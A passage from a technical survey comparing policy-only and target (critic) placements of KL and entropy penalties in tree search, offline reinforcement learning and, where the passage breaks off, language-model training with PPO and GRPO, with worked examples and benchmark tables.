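This is the derivative, with respect to the probability of a, of the objective

average of Q under π − β_N KL(μ ‖ π)

evaluated at the current visit shares. Each simulation therefore goes to the action whose extra probability would raise the objective most, and the visit shares move towards the policy that maximises it:

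π(a) = β_N μ(a) / ( x − Q(a) )

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in earlier sections. It weights each log-ratio by the prior, so it penalises raising the probability of rare actions less. At state B of the two-step example, with a coefficient of 1, the planner would take the rare action 67% of the time, compared with 17% under KL(π ‖ μ). The coefficient also shrinks during the search. The search normalises Q to lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale, with 18 actions and c = 1, the coefficient is 0.10 after 50 visits, 0.035 after 800 and 0.01 after 10,000. The planner therefore depends less on the network's prior as the search gets longer, until it relies mostly on the search's own values.

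AlphaZero computes the value of a state as the running average of r + γV(s′) over the simulations that passed through it. This backup has no penalty term, so AlphaZero penalises only the policy. The risk of several solutions, which we saw in the stay-or-exit problem, doesn't arise here because a search tree has a last step to work back from.

Visit shares approximate the exact solution crudely when there are few simulations. Even if the exact solution stays fixed, the gap can still reach (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 18 actions, that is 0.74 at 5 simulations and 0.25 at 50. Grill, Altché and colleagues therefore replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, the change helped a lot at 5 simulations per move and only marginally at 50. Most of the gain at 5 came from training the network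 towards the exact solution. On four simulated robot tasks, the change raised the score for running on two legs from 533 to 644 and moved the other three scores by less than 2%. Every version backed up unpenalised rewards, so the experiments support this account of the selection rule but don't test whether penalised values would be better.

### Human play as the reference

AlphaZero uses its prior to find good moves faster. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted a planner that plays both well and like a person, so staying near the reference was part of their goal.

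The chess experiments used networks trained to imitate online players of a given rating as the prior for an AlphaZero-style search with 50 simulations. A larger constant c keeps the search closer to the prior. On its own, the network for players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of those players' moves. With search, it predicted 54.0% at c = 5, 54.3% at c = 2 and 52.4% at c = 0.5. For professional Go players, the best setting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points. A little search probably improves the imitation because strong players also look ahead, while too much makes it less accurate. With some settings, the search also won more than 90% of games against the network alone.

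Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues wrote a new algorithm for it, piKL-hedge, in which each player maximises payoff minus β KL(π ‖ μ), where μ imitates human play. The algorithm plays out the same turn over and over against the other players' changing policies. After many rounds, its policy is close to

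π(a) proportional to μ(a) × exp( average payoff of a so far / β )

which is the formula from the two-step example. The search looks only one move ahead, and a value network trained on human games judges the resulting positions. That network includes no divergence, so the penalty is again policy-only. Its values also describe games between humans, which makes the method a close relative of one-step reinforcement learning.

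With β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as high against six copies of the imitation agent. With β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unpenalised search and predicted human moves about 6% better. In a mixed pool of agents, it averaged 32.9% of the score, against 31.3% for an unpenalised search. The standard errors were 0.7 percentage points each, so that lead could be chance, and the gain in strength is less clear than the gain in human likeness.

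An agent that must cooperate with people also has a reason to avoid future departures from the human policy, since a move may lead to a position where its partners can no longer follow its play. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) repeats search and imitation many times but always measures divergence from the original human policy, so that the agent doesn't drift away from human conventions. It also draws β from a range of values to imitate players of different skill.

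### Passing softened values up the tree

Maximum-entropy tree search (MENTS), from Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning*, changes both parts of the search. It selects actions at random, with probabilities

π(a|s) = (1 − ε_s) × exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / [ sum over actions b of exp( Q(s, b)/β ) ] + ε_s / |A|

where ε_s falls slowly as visits accumulate, and it backs up

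Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β ln [ sum over a′ of exp( Q(s′, a′)/β ) ]

This is the soft Bellman operator with an entropy bonus, so an action's value includes the entropy of all later choices. The coefficient β is called the temperature. Xiao and colleagues prove that, at a small enough temperature, the chance of choosing the wrong action falls almost exponentially with the number of simulations t. For UCT, the standard search method without a prior, the proven bound on that chance falls only as 1/t.

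The tests of MENTS covered five Atari games, with 500 simulations per move. A trained DQN evaluated positions for both MENTS and the baseline, which used AlphaGo's prior-guided selection rule.

| Game | DQN without search | Prior-guided search | MENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 19,280 | 21,952 | 18,576 |
| Breakout | 345 | 367 | 386 |
| Q*bert | 14,558 | 16,010 | 18,336 |
| Seaquest | 1,142 | 1,129 | 1,161 |
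| Space Invaders | 625 | 656 | 1,503 |

The large gain on Space Invaders did not reappear in a later test by Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020). In *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, MENTS scored 833 on the game and the baseline scored 778. The paper also introduced two relatives of MENTS: RENTS, which penalises KL divergence from the previous policy, and TENTS, which uses Tsallis entropy. TENTS came first or statistically tied for first in all 22 Atari games tested, MENTS in 17, RENTS in 16 and the prior-guided baseline in 6. The comparison was uneven, because Dam and colleagues tuned the temperature for each game but kept the baseline's exploration constant at 0.1 for all of them.

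TENTS has a theoretical advantage because its softened values stay closer to the plain ones. With 18 actions, a temperature of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the distortion at the root is 4.7, compared with 29 for MENTS. But all these methods differ from the baseline in both selection and backup, so we can't tell from their scores which change helped.

### A chain of ten states

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) shows how MENTS goes wrong on a row of ten states. At state d, going left ends the episode with a reward of (10 − d)/10, and going right leads to the next state or, from state 10, to a final reward. If the final reward is 1, the best plan is to go right every time, but if it is 0.5, the best plan is to go left immediately and take 0.9.

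When the final reward is 1, UCT settles for the 0.9, and in theory it may need a number of simulations given by a tower of ten exponentials to find anything better. MENTS at a temperature of 1 finds the reward quickly. But when the final reward is 0.5, MENTS still goes right, however long it searches, because it values going right at

ln [ exp(0.5) + exp(0) + exp(0.1) + … + exp(0.8) ] = 2.74

Most of this is the entropy of the nine remaining choices. Yu and colleagues found the same reward inflation in soft actor-critic.

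A KL penalty towards the uniform policy removes the inflation. Going right is worth 0.71, so the planner correctly goes left for a reward of 0.9. With a final reward of 1, however, going right is still worth only 0.71, and the planner wrongly goes left. Reaching the end takes nine more moves to the right, each with a reference probability of 1/2, which adds a divergence penalty of 9 ln 2 ≈ 6.2 for only 0.1 more reward. At a coefficient of 1, the planner goes right in both chains with the entropy backup and left in both with the KL backup. With a plain backup, it chooses correctly in both if the search explores enough.

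Lower temperatures also solve the problem. MENTS chooses correctly in the second chain below about 0.14, and the KL version chooses correctly in the first below about 0.016. Painter and colleagues prove that MENTS is safe whenever

β ≤ Δ / ( 3 H ln |A| )

where Δ is the smallest nonzero difference between two action values at the same state and H is the number of steps. For this chain the limit is 0.0048, about thirty times stricter than necessary. A planner can't calculate it without already knowing the values. Caution has a cost too, because at low temperatures MENTS explored too little to find the final reward of 1.

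Their own method, Boltzmann tree search (BTS), keeps the random selection but backs up the plain maximum, so the temperature affects only what the search explores. They prove that BTS converges to the best action at any temperature and that its expected shortfall falls exponentially with the number of simulations, so an exponential rate doesn't require softened values. A variant called DENTS adds the entropy of future choices to the selection rule, with a weight that can decline during the search, but still bases the final decision on plain values.

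A bonus for future entropy helped on a frozen-lake grid where only the goal gives a reward. Falling into a hole ends the episode, so no further entropy can be gained and the bonus steers the search away from holes. DENTS did about as well as MENTS there, which suggests that the bonus can be effective when applied in the selection rule. In a sailing task with frequent rewards, MENTS did slightly worse than BTS and DENTS.

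In Go, BTS beat MENTS by 75 games to 25, with similar numbers of simulations per move (5,375 and 4,851). Both methods averaged returns instead of taking maxima, because taking maxima had spread the networks' errors up the tree. DENTS drew 50–50 with BTS. TENTS, which had done best on Atari, lost 84–16 to an AlphaZero-style search.

The games between BTS and MENTS come closest to isolating the effect of the backup, but they test an entropy bonus, not a penalty for leaving the prior. A better experiment would cross two selection rules, AlphaZero's and random selection, with two backups, one plain and one that subtracts the KL divergence from the same prior. All four combinations would get equal simulations and tuning. The experiment could also vary search depth and add noise to the value network. If penalised backups help by smoothing out errors, their advantage should grow with the noise.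 If the benefit comes from exploration, changing the selection rule alone should produce it. Performance should be measured by plain reward, because a penalised backup has a built-in advantage on the penalised return.

### Why smooth values need fewer samples

Softened values have a proven advantage when the planner must estimate a value from random samples. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) studies how to estimate the value of a single state to within ε. The planner has a simulator that returns a random reward and next state for any action, and the number of states may be infinite.

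The classic method for ordinary values is sparse sampling (Kearns and colleagues, 1999). It draws about 1/ε² next states per action, then repeats the procedure from each one to estimate its value. In the version that Grill, Domingues and colleagues describe, each level of recursion shrinks the error by a factor of √γ. With γ = 0.9, reducing an initial error of 10 to 0.01 takes about 131 levels, and each level multiplies the number of samples. The total is of order (1/ε)^log(1/ε), which grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. Their algorithm for softened values, SmoothCruiser, needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

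The saving comes from the curvature of the softened maximum. Write F(Q) for β ln of the sum of exp(Q/β), and let Q̂ be a rough estimate of the true Q. Then

F(Q) ≈ F(Q̂) + average of ( Q − Q̂ ) over the actions of the softmax policy for Q̂

and the error is at most proportional to the square of the distance between Q and Q̂, divided by β. Suppose β = 1 and two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, so F is 1.598. If the planner overrates the first action by 0.1, it gets 1.654, which is 0.056 too high. The correction reduces the error to about 0.001.

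An estimate with an error of √ε is therefore good enough, and it takes about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². The correction is an average over a policy, so the planner can draw one action from that policy and estimate only that action's value precisely. This doesn't work with an ordinary maximum. If two actions are worth 1.00 and 0.95 and the planner ranks them in the wrong order, it estimates only the second action precisely, returns 0.95 and is still off by 0.05.

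The guarantee has little direct practical use. The number of samples for a rough estimate includes the factor 18/[(1 − γ)⁴ (1 − √γ)²], which is about 68 million at γ = 0.9. SmoothCruiser also estimates the value with the entropy bonus included. As with Liu's result for learning with a KL penalty, estimating the plain value to within ε requires setting β to about ε(1 − γ)/ln |A|. But SmoothCruiser uses its shortcut only when ε is below (1 − √γ)β/|A|, which never happens with such a small β, so it falls back on the slow recursion.

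Dam (2026), in *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing*, reduces the number of samples needed to about 1/ε³ by adding the next term of the approximation. In general, if the approximation's error shrinks as the k-th power of the error in Q̂, the planner needs about (1/ε)^(2 + 2/(k − 1)) samples. SmoothCruiser has k = 2 and Dam's method has k = 3, so for ε = 0.01 the number falls from 100 million to 1 million, ignoring constants. The extra term is a variance, which the planner can estimate from a few more sampled actions. Dam's penalty can also include information about which actions are interchangeable, and without that information it reduces to the entropy backup. The target is still a regularised value. Dam contrasts this with a method by Meunier and colleagues (2025), which keeps the entropy backup and corrects the sampling bias instead.

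Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, use a penalised backup to make values converge in undiscounted tasks, where the aim is the highest average reward per step. Under their reference policy, the starting state soon stops affecting which states are visited. Suppose that, after two steps of this policy, half of the probability is spread over the states in the same way from every starting state. If action values at a state differ by at most 1, a policy with a KL penalty of coefficient β keeps at least exp(−1/β) of each action's reference probability. Two rounds of updates then multiply the differences between value estimates by at most 1 − 0.5 exp(−1/β). This bound is 0.82 for β = 1, but for β = 0.1 it is too close to 1 to be useful. A larger β gives faster convergence but more bias.

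### A shorter horizon as a value penalty

When a task does have a discount factor γ, lowering it is another way to penalise values. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a planner estimates its model from limited data, planning with a lower γ can produce a better policy, as judged by the task's own γ, because errors in the model add up over a long horizon. Their bound on the loss from these errors contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which falls from 10,000 to 100 when the planning γ drops from 0.99 to 0.9.

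A low γ also limits which policies the planner can choose. If the rewards are known and γ = 0, the best policy always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the modelled transitions don't affect the choice of policy. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model. But a planner with a low γ neglects delayed rewards, so the best γ for planning rises as more data make the model more accurate.

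Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved for several learning methods that a lower discount factor is equivalent to an extra term in the loss. In the simplest case, lowering γ to γ′ subtracts (γ − γ′)V(s′) from the Bellman target. A critic that keeps the original γ makes the same update if it minimises

½ ( r + γ V̄(s′) − V(s) )² + (γ − γ′) V̄(s′) V(s)

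where V̄ is the current estimate, held constant. When values are positive, the second term lowers V(s) in proportion to the value of what follows. When they are negative, it raises V(s), so a shorter horizon makes a planner less pessimistic about future costs. The term involves no reference policy, and unlike CQL's penalty it doesn't single out actions that are missing from the data.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, explain when this goes wrong. Suppose the planner blends every estimated transition distribution P̂ with one fixed distribution ν, giving ν a weight of w. The action values become

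Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − w) × (average of V under P̂) + γw × (average of V under ν)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy in a task that never ends. The planner therefore behaves exactly as if it had lowered the discount factor to γ(1 − w). With w = 0.1, for example, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891.

A weight of 0.1 on ν is equivalent to adding one imaginary record to an action with 9 real ones, but 100 to an action with 900. The planner therefore adds the most imaginary records to the actions with the most real ones. With a hospital's records, it would give ν the same weight for the standard treatment as for one that doctors have tried only a few times. Rathnam and colleagues found that a lower discount factor performs poorly when the data are spread unevenly. They derived a formula that sets the weight separately for each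 state and action, which corrected the problem in small examples and in a simulator of cancer treatment.

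## How much of each penalty helps when learning from fixed data?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset depends more heavily on its penalties than a planner with a model does, because it can't check an uncertain action by simulating it. Two sets of experiments, on BRAC in 2019 and on its successor ReBRAC in 2023, compare the policy-only penalty with the target penalty directly. The target penalty had a small advantage in the first set and almost none in the second.

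### BRAC on four simulated robots

Wu and colleagues trained a policy for each of four MuJoCo robots and stopped while it was still mediocre. They used each policy to collect five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset came from the policy alone. In the other four, 40% of the data came from the policy, 40% from a noisier version of it and 20% from random actions. The kind or amount of noise differed across these four datasets.

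They tested both placements with four divergences: KL computed from a cloned policy, KL estimated by an extra network, maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance. For every combination of placement, divergence and robot, they tried six actor learning rates with five penalty coefficients, and kept the one of these 30 settings with the highest average return over the five datasets. Since both versions penalise the actor, the experiment tests whether adding a penalty in the critic helps.

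The table averages the returns over datasets and divergences. The last column counts the matched pairs (same robot, dataset and divergence) in which the target penalty did better.

| Robot | Policy before noise | Policy-only penalty | Target penalty | Target penalty ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 2,270 | 2,536 | 20 of 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 6,055 | 6,162 | 17 of 20 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 1,929 | 2,072 | 15 of 20 |
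| Walker2d | 1,439 | 2,821 | 3,032 | 15 of 20 |

The target penalty did better in 67 of 80 pairs, with average gains of 2% to 12%. This count overstates the evidence because the five datasets for each robot come from the same policy and share one choice of settings. The advantage also depended on the divergence. With Wasserstein distance, the policy-only penalty did better on six of the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

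Some of the gain may come from how Wu and colleagues tested the agents. At each step, they drew ten actions from the policy and took the one with the highest Q-value. The critic therefore helped choose actions during testing as well as training, and a penalised critic may simply have ranked the ten actions better.

The target penalty was slightly more sensitive to the settings than the policy-only penalty. Wu and colleagues also warn against reusing one divergence's settings for another. KL looked worse with the settings that were best for maximum mean discrepancy, but the difference disappeared once they tuned KL separately. They chose all settings by return in the real environment, which someone with only a dataset can't do. The critic's own value estimates predicted poorly which settings would perform well.

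### Very large coefficients in FOCAL

In *FOCAL*, Li, Yang and Luo (2020) built on BRAC for offline meta-learning, where an agent trains on recorded data from several related tasks and then has to infer which task it faces from a few recorded transitions. They tried both placements of the penalty and ran into a practical problem with the target penalty.

On complex tasks, the target penalty usually needed an extremely large coefficient before the critic converged. The coefficient was 1,000,000 for Ant and 500 for HalfCheetah, both of which had to run either forwards or backwards. On two other robot tasks, which used the policy-only penalty, 50 was enough.

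With a coefficient of 1,000,000, an average divergence of only 0.001 subtracts 1,000 from the target at every step, and up to 100,000 over all future steps at γ = 0.99. On Ant, the value estimates became very large negative numbers. On a walking robot with the policy-only penalty, they settled near the true return of about 200. Some penalty was necessary, since an earlier method without one produced estimates above 100 billion on Ant and above 100 million on the walking robot.

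This critic is supposed to predict reward minus penalties, so a large negative estimate isn't necessarily a mistake. But differences of a few units of reward are hard for a network to learn beside penalties of 100,000, and Li and colleagues report exploding gradients that interfered with a separate network that identifies the task. They therefore stopped training that network through the critic's loss. They kept the target penalty for Ant and HalfCheetah in their main results, which were generally better than those of earlier methods. Their report is evidence about numerical stability, but it doesn't show which placement earns more reward because they published no matched scores for the two.

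### ReBRAC's losses and scores

ReBRAC replaces BRAC's single coefficient with one for the actor and one for the critic. Tarasov and colleagues write its losses as follows:

Actor: choose π to maximise  Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ ( π(s) − a )²

Critic: choose Q to minimise  ( r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a′) − β₂ ( a′ − â′ )² ] − Q(s, a) )²

Here a and â′ are the recorded actions at s and s′, and a′ is the policy's action at s′.

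The two coefficients are on different scales. ReBRAC, like TD3+BC, divides the actor's Q by its average absolute value, so β₁ is relative to that average, and TD3+BC's default corresponds to β₁ = 0.4. The critic's β₂ is in units of reward. If |Q| averages 250 and both coefficients are 0.01, one unit of squared distance cancels 2.5 units of value in the actor's loss. In the critic's target it cancels 0.01, or at most 1 if the penalty applies at every future step with γ = 0.99.

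The squared distance also has a side effect that depends on its placement. If the recorded actions at a state vary, the average squared distance from them is

( policy's action − average recorded action )² + variance of the recorded actions

The policy can't change the variance of the recorded actions, so the variance doesn't affect the actor's update. But in the critic's target, it lowers the value of every state where the recorded actions vary, even if the policy takes the average action. For these states, the data often include the results of several different actions, so this part of the penalty can steer the agent away from states with good evidence.

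Tarasov and colleagues made several other changes to TD3+BC. They used three hidden layers instead of two, added layer normalisation to the critic, and removed TD3+BC's state normalisation. For the locomotion tasks, they raised the batch size to 1,024. For AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, they raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999. An AntMaze episode can last 1,000 steps with a reward only at the end, and γ = 0.99 would shrink that reward to 0.004% of its size.

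They tuned the coefficients for each dataset with four random seeds, then retrained with ten new seeds to get the scores below. They tuned TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL) the same way, but copied CQL's scores from other papers.

| Average score | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 locomotion datasets | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| 6 AntMaze datasets | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
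| 12 Adroit datasets (a robotic hand) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

SAC-RND penalises both the actor and the critic for unfamiliar actions. It scored slightly higher on locomotion, at 82.6, but only 12.9 on Adroit.

### Removing one penalty at a time

To find out which changes mattered, Tarasov and colleagues switched them off one by one and trained each version with four seeds.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All 36 datasets |
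|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| One shared coefficient | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Two hidden layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Tuned TD3+BC | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |

Without the actor penalty, the agent failed on almost every task. Without the critic penalty, average performance changed by +0.6% on locomotion, −4.1% on AntMaze and −1.8% on Adroit. The locomotion changes were −1.3% for HalfCheetah, +1.1% for Hopper and +2.0% for Walker2d. The Adroit changes were −4.2% for twirling a pen, +1.1% for opening a door, −2.8% for hammering a nail and +2.8% for moving a ball.

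Without the divergence penalty in its critic's target, ReBRAC is essentially TD3+BC with better networks and training settings. This version scores 71.5, compared with 58.3 for tuned TD3+BC and 72.2 for full ReBRAC, so about 95% of the improvement comes from changes other than the penalty. Much of it depends on layer normalisation in the critic, which helped far more than the penalty did. Other researchers have found that layer normalisation prevents runaway value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

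The agent fails so badly without the actor penalty because the target penalty can't replace it, whatever its size. When the policy takes an unfamiliar action at s′, the target penalty lowers the estimate for the recorded action that led to s′, but not the estimate for the unfamiliar action itself. An actor with no penalty of its own therefore still moves towards any action that the critic overrates. The two exceptions, HalfCheetah's random and medium datasets, fit this explanation. The agent did about as well on them without the actor penalty as with it, and Tarasov and colleagues had already set β₁ there to 0.001, 400 times weaker than TD3+BC's default.

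Most of the changes from removing the critic penalty are too small to separate from chance. On one AntMaze dataset and one Walker2d dataset, the tuned β₂ was already zero, so removing the penalty left the algorithm unchanged. The scores still fell by 13.1% and 7.0%, only because of differences between training runs. That AntMaze dataset accounts for nearly half of the domain's 4.1% drop. Scores on the largest mazes varied even more, with one rising by 23% without the penalty and another falling by 20%.

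### The tuned coefficients

For the locomotion and Adroit tasks, Tarasov and colleagues chose β₁ from four values between 0.001 and 0.1, and β₂ from 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The tables give the chosen pairs as β₁ / β₂. The "replay" datasets contain data from throughout a policy's training.

| Locomotion data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 / 0.1 | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0 |
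| Medium | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.001 | 0.05 / 0.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.01 / 0.001 | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Full-replay | 0.001 / 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Medium-expert | 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.1 / 0.001 | 0.01 / 0.5 |

| Adroit data | Pen | Door | Hammer | Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.01 |
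| Cloned | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

Some of the choices of β₁ make sense. Imitating random data would be useless, and on HalfCheetah and Hopper this data got the weakest actor penalty available. Hopper's expert data got the strongest. But Walker2d doesn't follow this pattern, because β₁ was 0.01 for both its random and expert data.

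The clearest pattern for β₂ is on Adroit, where the chosen value was 0.01 for all four expert datasets and 0.1 or 0.5 for the human and cloned datasets on three of the four tasks. However, on every task except the pen, ReBRAC scores below 7 with human and cloned data, so the values chosen for those datasets are close to arbitrary.

On AntMaze, β₁ was between 0.001 and 0.003 and β₂ between 0 and 0.002. Tarasov and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100, so reaching the goal is worth 100. If the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones by an average squared distance of 0.5, a β₂ of 0.002 subtracts at most 0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1 over all future steps. That is small compared with 100, so it isn't surprising that removing the β₂ penalty made little difference.

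The ablation therefore shows that a weak target penalty adds little, but it is weaker evidence about a strong one. On six datasets, the best β₂ was 0.5, the largest value available. When Tarasov and colleagues removed the penalty, all six scores fell, by 4.5 points on average, while the average score on the other thirty rose by 0.1. This is consistent with the target penalty helping only where it was large, but the fall could also be chance, because most of it comes from Hopper's medium-replay data and the cloned pen data, where scores vary widely between seeds.

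The tuning results are another hint that the penalty helps somewhat. If β₂ made no difference, the search would have picked zero for about seven of the 36 datasets, but it picked zero for only two.

BRAC and ReBRAC may have produced different results because ReBRAC added a much weaker penalty to a critic that was already more stable. BRAC used KL coefficients from 0.1 to 10 and applied them in full to a critic without layer normalisation.

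### Dropping or reshaping a penalty

When Tarasov and colleagues let trained agents continue learning in the real environment, they dropped the target penalty (β₂ = 0) and gradually halved β₁. ReBRAC's average score on ten AntMaze and Adroit datasets rose from 55.0 to 91.1, while TD3+BC's rose from 36.7 to 45.4. Relaxing the penalties makes sense at this stage because an agent that can try actions corrects its own overestimates. The researchers didn't run a version that kept the target penalty, so we don't know whether dropping it helped.

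*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the Bellman target unpenalised and instead redesigns the actor's penalty. During training, its method, VRQL, generates several candidate actions at each state and moves each one towards the recorded action and away from the other candidates. In an earlier method, DriftQL, the strength of the repulsion between two candidates depended only on the distance between them. In VRQL, a candidate with a low estimated value repels the others more strongly, so they tend to move towards better actions.

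VRQL averaged 90 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 84 for DriftQL. On the newer OGBench tasks, it raised the success rate from 60% to 74% in a giant maze and from 25% to 58% when moving two cubes. When Hao and colleagues reversed the value weighting, so that good candidates pushed hardest, the success rate fell almost to zero on two of three tasks. The method therefore depends on the critic ranking actions correctly, but that critic has no reference penalty.

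VRQL's 90 is well above the 76.8 that ReBRAC scored on the same datasets, but the two were not tested under the same conditions. Hao and colleagues used larger networks, measured the score after 500,000 training steps instead of a million, and copied the scores of competing methods from other papers. Still, the result shows that an agent can do very well on AntMaze with no divergence penalty in the critic's target. Of the 2025 methods described earlier, PARS keeps TD3+BC's cloning term only in the actor, while MCRQ also puts one in the critic's target.

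Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, start from ReBRAC and make the actor's step depend on how uncertain the critic is. For each action, they estimate the advantage A(a), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and the variance σ²(a) of the error in that estimate. The new policy π maximises

average over the actions of π of [ τ²/( τ² + σ²(a) ) × A(a) ] − β KL( π ‖ current policy )

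where τ² is the variance they expect in the true advantages. With τ² = 1, an advantage of 2 counts in full if the estimate is exact, but only as 0.5 if σ² = 3. This has the same effect as a larger KL coefficient for uncertain actions.

Oren and colleagues use an approximate version of this step in ReBRAC, estimating uncertainty from the disagreement between two critics. This raised the average score on four medium-replay datasets. The derivation assumes that the critic's errors average to zero, which is doubtful for unseen actions because the critic tends to overrate them. The weighting also shrinks an uncertain disadvantage as much as an uncertain advantage, so it isn't pessimistic, and a bad action that the critic is unsure about keeps more of its probability.

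### Two coefficients mean more tuning

A method with two coefficients has more settings to choose from than a method with one. For each locomotion and Adroit dataset, Tarasov and colleagues tried 20 pairs of coefficients for ReBRAC and five values of the single coefficient for TD3+BC. Across all three domains, they made four times as many tuning runs for ReBRAC as for TD3+BC, but no more than for IQL, which also has two settings to tune.

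Trying more settings also gives more chances of a lucky result. Suppose every setting is equally good, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of four settings will score about 5 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 9. Tarasov and colleagues avoided reporting these inflated scores by retraining the chosen settings with new seeds. A larger search can still find a genuinely better setting.

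They also calculated the best score to expect from picking a few settings at random from the grid and trying the resulting policies in the real environment.

| Policies tried | Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TD3+BC | 49.8 | 6.9 | 23.6 |
| 1 | IQL | 65.0 | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| 1 | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 67.9 | 44.1 |
| 5 | TD3+BC | 67.8 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| 5 | IQL | 72.9 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
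| 5 | ReBRAC | 74.8 | 78.3 | 57.8 |

ReBRAC beats TD3+BC on all three domains with the same number of tries, so extra tuning doesn't explain its lead. But someone who can try only one policy would do better with IQL on locomotion and Adroit.

The table compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the second coefficient helps. The ablation doesn't fully show this either, because Tarasov and colleagues chose β₁ with the critic penalty on and kept that value after turning the penalty off, which puts the policy-only version at a slight disadvantage. They did retune the version with one shared coefficient, and it came within 0.6 points of the full method.

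A fair test would use the same networks, discount factor and batch size for both placements, and express both coefficients on the same scale. It would try the same number of settings for each placement, including target penalties well above 0.5. The experimenters would choose settings by a rule fixed in advance, using either the dataset alone or a fixed number of trials in the real environment. They would then train again with the chosen settings and new seeds, and score the results by plain reward.

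They would also need to fix the number of seeds in advance. With four seeds per dataset, the gap between the two AntMaze averages (75.3 and 72.2) has a standard error of about 6 points, twice the gap. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 60 seeds for each dataset and version. At roughly half an hour each, the runs would take about 360 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Tarasov and colleagues used for the locomotion comparison.

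## Where should the KL penalty go when training language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives after the last token. It may come from a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer, or from a verifier, such as a program that checks the solution to a maths problem. The reference policy μ is normally the model before this training began.

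The penalty starts from the log-ratio of each token y_t, given the text s_t before it:

δ_t = ln( π(y_t|s_t) / μ(y_t|s_t) )

If we average the sum of these log-ratios over responses that the model writes, we get the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The usual aim is to maximise

average of [ reward − β × ( δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T ) ]

This objective sums the penalties over the response without discounting. The two best-known training algorithms implement it differently, and one omits the accumulated part.

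### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the standard way to train language models with it, which subtracts βδ_t from the reward at every token. The critic then learns to predict the remaining reward minus β times the remaining log-ratios, so this is a target penalty.

DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to each question (64 in the paper). A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage. GRPO puts the KL term directly in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04, to avoid complicating how the advantages are calculated. This makes it a policy-only penalty.

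Some later papers misstate where GRPO applies its KL penalty. For example, *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says in a footnote that GRPO has the penalty in the reward, as PPO does.

### What a token-level loss leaves out

Write K(s) for the KL divergence at state s. The total divergence is the average of K(s_1) + … + K(s_T) over the model's responses. A change in the policy affects this total in two ways, because it changes K at each state and it also changes which states the model reaches. The gradient therefore has two parts:

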